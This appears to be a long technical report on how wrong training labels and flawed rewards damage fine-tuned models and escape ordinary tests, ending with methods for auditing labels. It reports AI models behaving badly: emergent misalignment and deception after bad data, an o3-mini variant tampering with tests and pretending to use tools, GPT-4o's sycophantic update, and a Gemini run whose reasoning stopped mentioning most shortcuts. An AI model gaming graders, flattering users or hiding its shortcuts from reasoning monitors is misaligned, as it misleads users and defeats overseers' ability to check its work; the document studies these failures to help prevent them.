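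Wang and colleagues found evidence of such personas inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to find features that became more active after training on wrong answers. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment normally activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them. Several other influential features activate on sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. A "bad boy" persona also appeared in the written reasoning of some reasoning models trained to give wrong answers.

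Li and colleagues dispute that the fine-tuned models acquire a general evil persona. They used the starting model's internal activity to measure how far each test question was from the training questions, and compared this distance with how harmful the fine-tuned model's answer was. Questions closer to the training data got more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they simply instructed four models to act evil, the correlation averaged only −0.08 and varied widely between models.

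In another test, the researchers took the internal direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed that direction from a model trained on bad medical advice. The medical model's share of misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. Removing the medical model's own misalignment direction instead reduced the share to 1.3%.

These results suggest an evil persona whose influence is strongest when a question resembles the bad training data, and are hard to explain with one that takes over everywhere. If the influence does vary this way, training a model on a company's faulty advice about one medicine would be more likely to affect its answers about other treatments than its answers about travel.

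### How many wrong answers it takes

Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and wrong answers, keeping the total at 6,000. Subtly wrong health advice caused mild misalignment when it made up 25% of the data, but insecure code did so only at 75%. They don't regard 25% as a safe limit, partly because the toxic persona feature became more active at 5%. They found that just over a hundred correct examples could suppress misalignment caused by insecure code.

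*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) looks for a threshold directly but gives three conflicting answers. According to the abstract, having 10% to 25% of answers wrong dramatically harms performance in the model's own field but not its moral alignment. In the results section, the same amounts have "insignificant effects" on both. According to the conclusion, even 10% causes a dramatic drop in both performance and safety.

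They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples at a time, with 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the answers correct. The point marked "100% correct" in their graphs is GPT-4o without fine-tuning. They never trained a model on correct answers alone, so comparisons with that point combine the effect of wrong answers with the effect of fine-tuning.

The table gives their results for obviously wrong answers in finance and law. A model judge graded about 100 answers in each field. The "evil" columns show the percentage of harmful answers to a separate set of questions, mostly unrelated to the field.

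| Wrong answers in training | Finance: excellent | Finance: dangerous | Finance: evil | Law: excellent | Law: dangerous | Law: evil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 89 | 0 | 0% | 78 | 0 | 0% |
| 10% | 16 | 0 | 0% | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| 25% | 14 | 0 | 0% | 5 | 1 | 0% |
| 50% | 17 | 10 | 0% | 6 | 6 | 0% |
| 75% | 6 | 51 | 9.5% | 5 | 37 | 2.3% |
| 90% | 2 | 72 | 22.5% | 0 | 87 | 29.7% |

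The fall in excellent finance answers from 89 to 16 probably explains the warning in the conclusion. Most of the answers that lost the "excellent" rating were still rated "good". Wrong training answers are unlikely to be the main cause of the fall, because the number of excellent answers is no lower when 50% of the training answers are wrong than when 10% are. More likely, the training answers were plainer or shorter than GPT-4o's own, and the model learned to write like them.

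The columns for dangerous and evil answers are more informative. Dangerous advice within the field is rare when up to 25% of the training answers are wrong and common at 75%. Evil answers on other subjects appear only at 75% and above. Subtle errors follow a similar pattern. When 90% of the training answers are wrong, the rate of evil answers is 38.9% in finance and 46.5% in law, and it is zero in both fields at 50% or below. The models trained on bad code gave no evil answers at any level.

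Even these figures need some caution. The table that should show the evil rates for health repeats the finance figures, so the study has no usable result for the field where Wang and colleagues saw misalignment with 25% wrong answers. A column headed "Alignment %" shows zero for several models with no bad answers, and some of the counts for subtle errors add up to 50 instead of 100. The tables support a rough claim that GPT-4o could be trained on finance or legal answers that were up to half wrong without becoming harmful on general questions, but they don't support the claim that 10% is catastrophic.

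In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a much lower threshold after mixing wrong medical answers into general instruction data. They found that 1% of bad data can reduce honesty by more than 20%, but only in one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, while Llama-3.1-8B lost 8%.

A separate test of deception gave uneven results. Qwen's deception rate was 21.7% before any fine-tuning, 18.9% after training on normal data, and 22.8% when 2% of bad data was added. The last two rates differ by only about seven answers if the test had 180 questions, as the percentages suggest. Llama's rate was 25.7% with no bad data, 21.1% with 5%, 30.6% with 30%, and 26.7% with 50%. These erratic figures are weak evidence that 1% of bad data is enough to change behaviour.

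The threshold also depends on how a tester prompts the model. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Its rate of misaligned answers to general questions stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the mix was insecure code. But when they told the model to put its answers inside a Python string, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code, and they still found some misalignment with 5%.

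Another of their experiments resembles a systematic error in one part of the data. They trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and included a poisonous ingredient. The rest were normal recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. A faulty source that supplied all the answers about one product might have a similar effect, even if it made up a small share of the dataset.

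*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that harmful examples differ in how much misalignment they cause, and that the most damaging ones vary from model to model. The noise rate alone is therefore not enough to predict whether misalignment will appear.

### Whether honest mistakes have the same effect

In most of these experiments, a language model was told to write wrong answers, and many of those answers would injure someone who followed them. An annotator's occasional mistakes differ in both respects, but some ordinary datasets contain many errors. In a sample of Hosen's study-abroad data, the share of wrong answers was higher than the 25% share of wrong health advice that misaligned GPT-4o.

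Wang and colleagues looked for the effect using human-written data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 5,000 naturally occurring poor answers to mathematics questions and, separately, on 6,000 functions with security flaws from real software projects. For comparison, they used good mathematics answers and secure functions. The flawed code contrasts particularly usefully with Betley and colleagues' dataset because programmers had presumably introduced most of the flaws by accident.

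Some of these models gave misaligned answers, but they also became incoherent. Among models that remained coherent, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned. Bad human data was only slightly, and not consistently, more harmful than good human data, and the toxic persona feature was not very active. When GPT-4o lightly reworded the human answers before training, both incoherence and misalignment fell. The researchers think the problem was probably the unfamiliar style of human text, which is a different effect from emergent misalignment.

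This is the most direct evidence that honest errors are less dangerous than generated bad advice, but it is not conclusive. Some models became incoherent after only five or ten training steps, so the coherent ones may have had little time to learn the errors. The researchers say they can't rule out emergent misalignment from human data.

A later experiment, by contrast, shows that much of the misalignment has a cause other than bad answers. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) collected human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. They made one dataset from the most upvoted answers and another, for the same questions, from the most downvoted. Even the upvoted answers caused broad misalignment in their models. The downvoted answers caused more, which suggests that bad answers do some harm. However, votes are a rough guide to correctness,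 since readers may downvote an answer for being rude or unclear.

The amount of training could explain part of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually increased as the loss on the bad training data fell. In one series of runs on risky financial advice, they tried different learning-rate schedules, and none let the model learn the bad advice equally well while remaining much safer. A dataset can therefore look harmless because the model has barely learned it. Since scattered errors are among the last things a model learns, any broader effect from them should appear late in training.

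Experiments that vary the severity of mistakes show more clearly which errors are likely to affect behaviour on other subjects. In 2025 Anthropic published work by Chen and colleagues on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as evil or dishonesty. Chen and colleagues found that training on invalid solutions to mathematics problems increased a model's tendency towards evil. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same collection of datasets and tested it for deception. The deception rate was 24.0% after training on correct mathematics, 24.3% with subtle mistakes and 31.1% with severe ones. For medical answers, the corresponding rates were 22.2%, 29.4% and 34.5%. Subtle mistakes in the medical answers therefore raised the deception rate by 7.2 percentage points, while those in mathematics barely changed it.

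*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) extended the mathematics experiment to five levels of wrongness and added trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. None of the answers contained harmful advice. A model wrote wrong answers and rewrote them three times, making them worse each time, and another model graded the results. For one mathematics problem whose answer is 108, the mildest wrong solution had correct working but ended with 110. Solutions at the worst level were based on a misreading of the problem and made little sense throughout. Answers to a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower ranged across the levels from Madrid to "floating in the Gulf of Mexico".

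The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, an open model released in April 2026, separately on each level. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% with the mildest errors to over 60% with the worst. In all four subjects, misalignment was closely related to how improbable the wrong answers were under the starting model. After training, the model gave wrong answers when it wrote freely but still assigned more probability to the true ones in multiple-choice questions. Its general knowledge scores barely changed in most cases.

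Every answer in each wrong dataset was wrong, so the experiment does not show what a few errors among many correct answers would do. But the gradient agrees with the persona calculation, in which a mistake that a competent author might make has a much weaker effect than an absurd one. Typing errors are closest to the mildest level, and software faults may be the accidental errors closest to the worst. For example, a script that shifts a column by one row pairs every question with another question's answer, and a capable model would find most of those answers very improbable.

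OpenAI's finding that subtle errors did slightly more harm than obvious ones seems to contradict this. One possible reason is that an answer can look plausible to a layperson even when the model gives it a low probability. GPT-4o had written both the correct and the subtly wrong health advice, so it probably had enough medical knowledge to tell them apart. The subtly wrong health advice could also hurt someone, unlike a wrong cooking time, so it may be a stronger sign of a malicious author.

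Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also tested changes to individual facts, which are closer to outdated labels. They chose 12 facts for which the starting model clearly preferred the true version, such as Britain's vote to leave the European Union. For each fact, they generated two sets of answers that asserted the same falsehood. For one set, they told the model writing the answers to state the false claim and never admit it was false. For the other, they gave that model a description of a world in which the claim was true, including the claim's consequences. They removed these instructions before training.

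The answers based on a coherent alternative world caused less misalignment than the other answers for 11 of the 12 facts. They also led the model to adopt the false claim more fully, according to a probe of its internal activity. Models trained on the other answers tended to be more misaligned when the probe still ranked the truth well above the falsehood.

Consistent but outdated answers in a developer's data may be less likely to change the model's general behaviour, but only because the model learns them as facts. It may then keep giving them when challenged, as in Slocum and colleagues' experiments. A correct update could also cause problems, because the model cannot distinguish a new fact that contradicts its earlier training from an error. The researchers did not test true updates of this kind.

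The form of the examples also affects how much misalignment they cause. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Advice generally caused more misalignment than code, and changing the format alone reduced the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%. Wrong answers in a customer service dataset may therefore be riskier than wrong one-word labels in a classification task, although none of these studies tested one-word labels. One of Li and colleagues' datasets caused misalignment even though it contained no factual errors, only unpopular tastes such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

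Faulty rewards in reinforcement learning can have effects that don't show up in answers to the usual test questions. Wang and colleagues studied a version of o3-mini trained on programming tasks with a grader that did not detect tampering with the tests. By the end of training, the model cheated on about 80% of tasks. It gave no misaligned answers to the 44 standard prompts, but it was more likely than a model trained with a stricter grader to pretend it had used tools it lacked and to remove safety checks. The faulty tests in SWE-Gym also reward some wrong fixes, but a model that passes a weak test without trying to cheat is not learning to tamper with tests, so the same harm does not necessarily follow.

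Users can sincerely give ratings that a developer would consider wrong. Hu and colleagues simulated therapy conversations in which some users wanted approval for harmful plans, such as binge drinking after a day at work. The simulated users rated the replies, and the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the highest-rated conversations. Its deception rate was 27.9% with no such users, 30.5% when they made up 10% of users, 28.8% at 20%, 33.5% at 50% and 36.5% at 100%. The increase at 10% is only about five answers on a 180-question test and mostly disappears at 20%, so the evidence of harm is convincing only when at least half the users reward bad advice.

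## Why the damage passes ordinary tests and goes unnoticed in use

Developers normally test a fine-tuned model before they release it and watch how people respond to it afterwards. Both checks often miss the damage caused by label errors. The test may contain the same errors as the training data or too few questions about the affected subject, and users often can't tell that an answer is wrong.

### Held-out sets with the same errors

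A developer usually makes a held-out set by putting aside a random part of the labelled data before training, so the set has errors from the same sources as the training data. If those errors are random, the developer can still use the set to compare models. The mixing formula applies to test scores too, so with 20% of the labels flipped in a two-class task, a model that is right 95% of the time scores 77%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 74%. Both scores are too low, and the gap between them shrinks from five points to three, but the better model still scores higher.

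Systematic label errors can make a damaged model score higher than a sound one. In the example of the 10,000 customer complaints, a script flipped 80 of the 100 labels for one product. A random held-out set of 1,000 similar complaints would include about ten on that product, eight of them with flipped labels. A model that has learned the error gets all ten wrong but matches eight labels, while a model that gets all ten right matches only two. If the two models score the same on the other complaints, the damaged one scores 0.6 points higher overall. Scoring the product separately is even more misleading, because the damaged model appears to be 80% accurate and the sound one 20%.

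Dawei Zhu's doctoral thesis, *Understanding, Combating, and Leveraging Imperfect Data in Natural Language Processing* (2025), examines early stopping, in which a developer ends training when the held-out score peaks. Zhu fine-tuned pre-trained language models such as RoBERTa to classify text. When the label errors were unrelated to the text, a held-out set that also contained errors was good enough to pick the stopping point, and the resulting models did about as well as those from much more complicated methods. Scattered errors in the held-out set fall on different examples from those in training, so memorising the training errors lowers the held-out score.

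When the errors depended on the text, the models learned them quickly, often faster than they learned the correct labels, and the noisy held-out set became unreliable. Zhu studied errors from automatic labelling, which often relies on simple rules. A rule might mark every review containing "great" as positive, including "a great disappointment". If the same rule labels the held-out set, the model's score can keep rising as it learns the rule's mistakes.

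Public test sets have this problem too. Several studies that Zhu cites found errors in about 5% of the annotations in both the training and test parts of CoNLL-03, a standard collection of news text for training models to recognise names. A model that labelled everything correctly would therefore score only around 95%, and scoring much higher would require reproducing some of the errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (2021) examined naturally occurring errors in ten common test sets for images, text and audio, and warned that they could mislead developers about which model is best.

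### Averages and small slices

Even a test with perfect labels can miss the damage if it reports only an average. If a model's accuracy falls from 95% to 5% on a slice that makes up 1% of the test and stays at 95% on the rest, its overall accuracy is

0.99 × 95% + 0.01 × 5% = 94.1%.

The drop is 0.9 points. On a test of 1,000 items, a 95% score has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05/1,000), or about 0.7 points, which is how much it would typically vary between random sets of questions. A developer comparing scores on two separate random tests would need roughly 5,000 items in each to distinguish the drop from chance with any confidence. Twenty correctly labelled questions about the slice would be enough, since the number of correct answers would fall from about 19 to about 1.

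Even when both models answer the same 1,000 questions, the damage can be hard to detect. The damaged slice would account for about nine lost correct answers, but fine-tuning also changes answers elsewhere. If the model gains 15 correct answers on other questions and loses 15, the developer sees 24 losses and 15 gains, a difference that could easily be chance. Fine-tuning may also improve accuracy on the other 99% of questions. If that accuracy rises from 95% to 96.5%, the overall score rises to 95.6% despite the damage, and the developer sees an improvement.

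In *Fault Lines*, Jackson, Groth and Harmouch (2025) measured what happens when wrong labels are concentrated in one group of people. They tested 22 kinds of classifier on 15 datasets, on subjects such as hospital readmission, loan repayment and unemployment. In one set of experiments they flipped training labels at random. In another they applied a noise rate of 30% within a single subgroup, such as people living in poverty, with most of the flips in one direction, which made only about 7% of all labels wrong.

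Random errors did little harm. CatBoost, one of the strongest classifiers, averaged 85.1% accuracy with clean labels and 83.6% with 30% to 40% of them flipped. Concentrated errors did more damage at the same overall rate, but the overall score didn't always reflect it. AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones, hardly changed on datasets about income and public health insurance, even though the gaps between groups widened substantially.

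The unemployment dataset is an extreme case. Accuracy stayed at about 97% whether or not the labels contained errors. The researchers also measured how much the share of unemployed people correctly identified by the classifier differed between groups. For logistic regression, a simple and widely used method, this gap rose from about 0.16 with clean labels to about 0.79 with concentrated errors. Accuracy was a poor guide because only about 3.5% of the people in the data were unemployed, so a classifier that never predicted unemployment would have scored over 96%.

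A variant of the mixing formula may explain how the gap could grow so much. If 30% of the employed people in a subgroup are mislabelled "unemployed", a model learns a probability of p + 0.3(1 − p) for someone whose true probability of being unemployed is p. This exceeds 0.5 once p is above about 0.29, so the model predicts unemployment for people in that subgroup on much weaker evidence than for anyone else. If few people have a true probability between 0.29 and 0.5, overall accuracy barely changes.

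Comparing the groups one at a time can still miss some of the damage. Jackson and colleagues also ran a version in which errors fell only on people who belonged to two groups, about 4% of the unemployment data. CatBoost's accuracy dropped by 0.12%, but across the classifiers some gaps rose by up to 700%. Increases that large probably started from small gaps. In the hospital data, they made errors more common among older patients. Patients aged 30 to 40 had fewer wrong labels but a larger disparity, because the errors among older patients had distorted the classifier's false alarms. A developer who checked only the group with the most bad labels would have missed that disparity.

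These classifiers work on tables with columns for age, race or income. A language model's conversations usually have no such columns, so a developer may not know which slices to compare. Reliable comparisons also require correct test labels. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics* (2023) found that errors in either training or test labels can distort comparisons between groups, including comparisons of how accurate a model's stated probabilities are for each group.

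### Benchmarks that ask about something else

A benchmark may have no questions about what the model has learned wrongly. In *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues trained language models on text in which they had planted medical misinformation. The models became more likely to produce harmful medical errors, but on the benchmarks that researchers routinely use for medical language models, they scored as well as models trained on clean text.

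Alber and colleagues planted the errors deliberately in pre-training text, so their study doesn't measure how much harm accidental errors do in fine-tuning. But the benchmarks would be just as likely to miss an accidental error on a subject they don't cover. Question format may matter too. Many medical benchmarks are multiple-choice, and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' models did better in that format than when they wrote freely.

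### Rewards that rise with the damage

During reinforcement learning, developers watch the average reward most closely, and it should rise as the model improves. But it also rises when the model learns to match wrong answer keys. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the average reward was far higher with wrong keys than with correct ones, so a developer who judged the two runs by their reward curves would have chosen the model trained on wrong keys.

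Accuracy on a first attempt can also hide a loss. Researchers often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

averaged over the problems. Imagine a starting model that has a 30% chance of solving each of ten problems on any one attempt. Its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@8 is 94%. After training, it always solves four of the problems and never solves the other six. Its pass@1 has risen to 40%, but its pass@8 has fallen to 40% as well.

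Zhu and Kang saw a much milder version of this. Their model trained only on wrong answer keys beat the starting model when each had a single attempt, but fell up to 6.1% behind it when they had several. Training on correct keys did better than both at every number of attempts tested. A developer who used the usual single-attempt test and had no clean training run for comparison would therefore have seen a modest improvement.

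The loss matters little to someone who asks a question once and takes the answer, but more in a product that generates several solutions and keeps one that passes a check, as some programming tools do. It could also limit later reinforcement learning, which can strengthen a correct solution only if the model sometimes produces it.

Training on wrong keys produced two other signs of trouble. The model's choice of words became more predictable during training, with entropy, a measure of variety, about 9% lower than in the run with correct keys. Its answers also became shorter, averaging 932 tokens on AIME, the hardest of the mathematics tests, compared with 1,343 after training on correct keys. With only 10% of keys wrong, answers were 76 tokens shorter than with correct keys. Both signs are hard to interpret without a clean run, and a developer might well welcome shorter answers because they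 cost less to produce.

### Judges that share the mistake

Many developers use a language model to grade free text. This works best when the grader's mistakes are unrelated to those of the model it grades. If the same language model wrote the training answers and grades the fine-tuned model's answers, it may mark the errors it introduced as correct.

For example, suppose the starting model gets 150 of 1,000 answers wrong and the judge catches 80% of these mistakes, which gives a measured error rate of 12%. After fine-tuning, 300 answers are wrong, but 220 of them repeat false claims that the judge marks as correct. The judge catches 80% of the other 80, so the measured rate falls to 6.4% even though the true rate has doubled from 15% to 30%. Hosen guarded against this by using a judge from a different model family than the model that wrote the study-abroad data. This protection is only partial,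 because models trained on much of the same public text may have learned the same false claims.

Human reviewers may also miss the damage. Most of the words in a wrong answer may be fine, so fine-tuning on such answers needn't worsen a model's grammar, tone or layout. Reviewers who lack the knowledge or time to check the facts have little else to judge by, and may reward polish, as some of HelpSteer2's raters seem to have done.

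Developers also can't rely on the model to be uncertain when it is wrong. Where most of a slice's labels are wrong, the model can give wrong answers with high confidence, and a system that sends only uncertain cases to a person would miss them. Slocum and colleagues' experiments with false claims suggest that asking the model to reconsider may not help either.

### What users can report

Once a model is in use, people may learn the correct answer late or never. A student who reads in a model's answer that international students can join Medicare after a year in Australia might discover the mistake only when they need a doctor. A bank that refuses a loan because of a model's prediction never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

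Even when the truth is available, few users are likely to report an error. Suppose a service answers 10,000 questions a day, and 1% of them concern a subject where the model is wrong 95% of the time. It gives 95 wrong answers a day on that subject. If one user in ten recognises the mistake and one in fifty of those reports it, the developer receives about one report every five days. The other 9,900 questions, with an ordinary error rate of 5%, would produce about one report a day. Unless someone sorts the reports by subject, the problem is hard to see. These reporting rates are invented, and users with expert knowledge would catch more of the errors.

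Approval ratings are easier to collect than corrections, but they measure whether an answer pleased someone. A user who doesn't know that an answer is wrong may rate it highly, and a correct answer may get a low rating because it is unwelcome.

### ChatGPT's sycophancy in April 2025

OpenAI has described how favourable ratings helped a faulty update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, pass the company's tests. The update, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

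The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the added reward probably made the sycophancy worse.

Before the release, automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like it. The company says it judges A/B tests by measures that include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The test therefore relied partly on the same kind of signal that the update had just begun to reward. A held-out set from a faulty source has a similar weakness, because it repeats the errors in the training data.

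Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly identify sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. The company had to choose between the favourable figures and a few people's impressions, and it released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

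By Sunday 27 April, two days after the full release, OpenAI realised that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI has since said that it will consider blocking a release over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good.

A thumbs-up can accurately record that someone liked a reply, so it need not be a label error in the ordinary sense. OpenAI's mistake was to give the ratings too much influence on training and to treat them as evidence of the behaviour it wanted. Correcting individual ratings would not have fixed this.

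The GPT‑4o case also probably makes detection look easier than it usually is. The change affected the model's manner in all sorts of conversations, and ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A company whose model gives wrong refund advice for one product has far fewer chances to notice the error.

### A misapplied penalty at Google

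Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers also read this reasoning for signs that a model is taking shortcuts, such as writing code that passes a test without solving the task. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes how a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well.

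Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, so a developer who searched for those words would have seen a large improvement. But features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

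If the 26% increase applies to the shortcuts, there were 126 by the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less often, although it comes from only one small run and one comparison.

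This could happen even if every answer key and preference label was correct. The penalty discouraged something Google did want to discourage, but it also affected the text in which the model described what it was doing. When a wrong key teaches a model a wrong answer, a developer who has the right answer can still find the mistake. Here the training made the model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence, so even a careful reader of it would have missed many of the shortcuts. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for similar mistakes with its models' written reasoning (the chain of thought, or "CoT"), and warns that accidentally training on material a developer meant to keep for testing can make the developer's evaluations radically misleading.

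## Finding wrong labels before training

Before fine-tuning, a developer can check the labels directly instead of inferring errors from a model's scores. Reading every label usually costs too much, so developers check a random sample or use software to pick out the labels most likely to be wrong.

### Auditing a random sample

To estimate a noise rate, a developer needs a sample in which every example was equally likely to be chosen. The first 100 records in a file are unsuitable because they may all come from one annotator. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* that a sample picked by an error-finding program can give a biased estimate. If examples depend on one another, the developer should sample them in groups, for instance by drawing whole conversations instead of single turns.

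Someone else then labels the sampled items without seeing the recorded labels, since a reviewer who sees a plausible label may accept it. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) did this in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* when they rechecked doubtful items from four datasets. Two experts labelled each item separately, in shuffled order, without seeing the original label or a model's answer, and then discussed their disagreements. A mismatch isn't necessarily an error, so reviewers have to consult the written guideline, as in Tai and Li's test.

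If the true noise rate is e, the chance of finding no errors in n items is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for e gives the highest rate that the clean sample leaves plausible, with 95% confidence:

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

Finding no errors in a sample of 100 items means the noise rate is below about 3%, and finding none in 300 means the rate is below about 1%. A dataset of 10,000 items could still contain 300 wrong labels even if a sample of 100 had no errors.

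Estimates of the error rate are also imprecise when reviewers do find errors. Klie and colleagues calculate that if 5% of labels are wrong, a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, and a sample of 200 has one of about 2.75. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), a survey of papers that introduced text datasets, found that only 18% of those with human annotation reported an error rate. The median sample was 200 items, and the survey recommends at least 500.

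A large sample doesn't help if the reviewers miss errors. TACRED is a dataset about relations between people, organisations and other things named in a sentence. Its creators inspected 300 items and estimated that 6.7% were wrong, but another team later checked every item and found that 23.9% were. At that rate, a random sample of 300 should have contained about 72 errors, and chance would almost never reduce that to 20, although the survey presents the gap as a lesson about sample size. More likely, the two teams defined errors differently, or the first one looked less carefully.

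A developer who only needs to decide whether to accept a batch of labels can often stop checking sooner. In acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing, the developer chooses an acceptable and an unacceptable error rate in advance, then checks items until the result is clear. Klie and colleagues simulated this on CoNLL-03, where 6.4% of sentences contain an annotation error. With 1% as the acceptable rate and 3% as the unacceptable one, a fixed sample needed 585 checks. Checking sentences one at a time took about 92 checks on average and nearly always led to rejecting the batch.

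### Rare slices

In the earlier example of 10,000 customer complaints, 100 concern one product and 80 of those have flipped labels. A random sample of 100 complaints will contain about one on that product, and has a 45% chance of containing none of the flipped labels. For a sample of 300, the chance is about 9%. The developer would correctly conclude that the noise rate, which is 0.8%, is below 3%, but would have learned almost nothing about the product.

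Stratified sampling solves this by drawing a set number of items from every slice. With 100 products and five complaints from each, the audit takes 500 checks. The chance that all five complaints about the damaged product have correct labels is about 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. Five checks would often miss milder damage. If 10% of a product's labels were wrong, all five would be correct 59% of the time. Even 20 clean checks only show, with 95% confidence, that a slice's noise rate is below 14%.

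The developer can still estimate the overall noise rate by multiplying each slice's rate by its share of the dataset and adding the results. A simple average would give small slices too much weight. Stratifying requires that someone recorded the relevant feature, such as the product, the annotator or the script that produced the label.

### Agreement between annotators

About half of the papers with human annotation in the survey reported how far annotators agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa is a common measure for two annotators. It compares the share of items on which they agree, p_o, with the share on which they would agree by chance, p_e:

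κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Say two annotators read 100 support tickets. Both mark 20 as "refund" and 60 as "no refund", and they disagree on the other 20, with each marking 10 of those as "refund". They agree on 80%. Each used "refund" for 30% of tickets, so by chance they would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.52.

Rare labels can make kappa low even when annotators nearly always agree. If two annotators label 100 tickets, both marking one as "refund" and 95 as "no refund", and each alone marks two of the other four as "refund", they agree on 96% of tickets but kappa is only 0.31. They agree on only one of the five tickets that either marked as "refund", and those may be the tickets the developer cares about. Fleiss' kappa handles three or more annotators. It measures agreement as the average share of annotator pairs that agree on an item, and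 estimates chance agreement from how often the whole group used each label.

Comparing annotators in pairs can also identify individuals who are mislabelling. In the Wikipedia comments that Ghiasvand and colleagues used, annotators' agreement with the reference labels ranged from 9% to 100%. An annotator who agrees only 9% of the time when choosing between two labels has probably swapped them, and would have a negative kappa with most other annotators.

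Annotators can agree with each other and still be wrong. If both think a request for store credit counts as a refund, and the guideline says it doesn't, they can get a kappa of 1 with every such ticket mislabelled. Annotators for BIRD, a text-to-SQL benchmark, worked double-blind, and experts then reviewed the results. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, still found errors in 263 of 498 BIRD test items, or 53%. Many items repeated the same misunderstanding. Nine questions about patients calculated age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year, which is wrong for anyone whose birthday is still to come that year. Five questions about schools also included school districts, because the database notes described the column that separates them as not useful.

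### Confident learning

Confident learning is a method for finding labels that conflict with the predictions of a model trained on the same dataset. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) presents the version used in Cleanlab, the program that Pan and colleagues ran on preference data.

The developer first needs predictions from a model that has not seen the label in question, since a model may have memorised the labels it trained on. Northcutt and colleagues usually split the data into four parts, trained on three and predicted the fourth, and repeated this until every example had a prediction. Here are eight invented support tickets with the resulting probabilities:

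| Ticket | Recorded label | Probability of "refund" | Probability of "no refund" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. I want my money back for this broken kettle | Refund | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| B. You charged me twice, please return one payment | Refund | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| C. How do I change my delivery address? | Refund | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| D. Lovely kettle, if you enjoy wet floors. Have it back | Refund | 0.20 | 0.80 |
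| E. Where is my parcel? | No refund | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| F. Which colours does the kettle come in? | No refund | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| G. Cancel my order and send my money back | No refund | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| H. Can I pay in instalments? | No refund | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The threshold for each class is then the average probability the model gives that class on the examples labelled with it. For "refund" this is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.05 + 0.20)/4 = 0.525, and for "no refund" it is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.15 + 0.80)/4 = 0.70. Each class has its own threshold because the model may generally be more confident about one class than another.

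The method then counts likely swaps. A ticket probably belongs to a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold, and if it reaches both thresholds, the class with the higher probability wins. Tickets C and D have the label "refund" but reach the threshold for "no refund", while G has the label "no refund" but reaches the threshold for "refund". The counts are:

| Recorded label | Probably "refund" | Probably "no refund" |
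|---|---|---|
| Refund | 2 | 2 |
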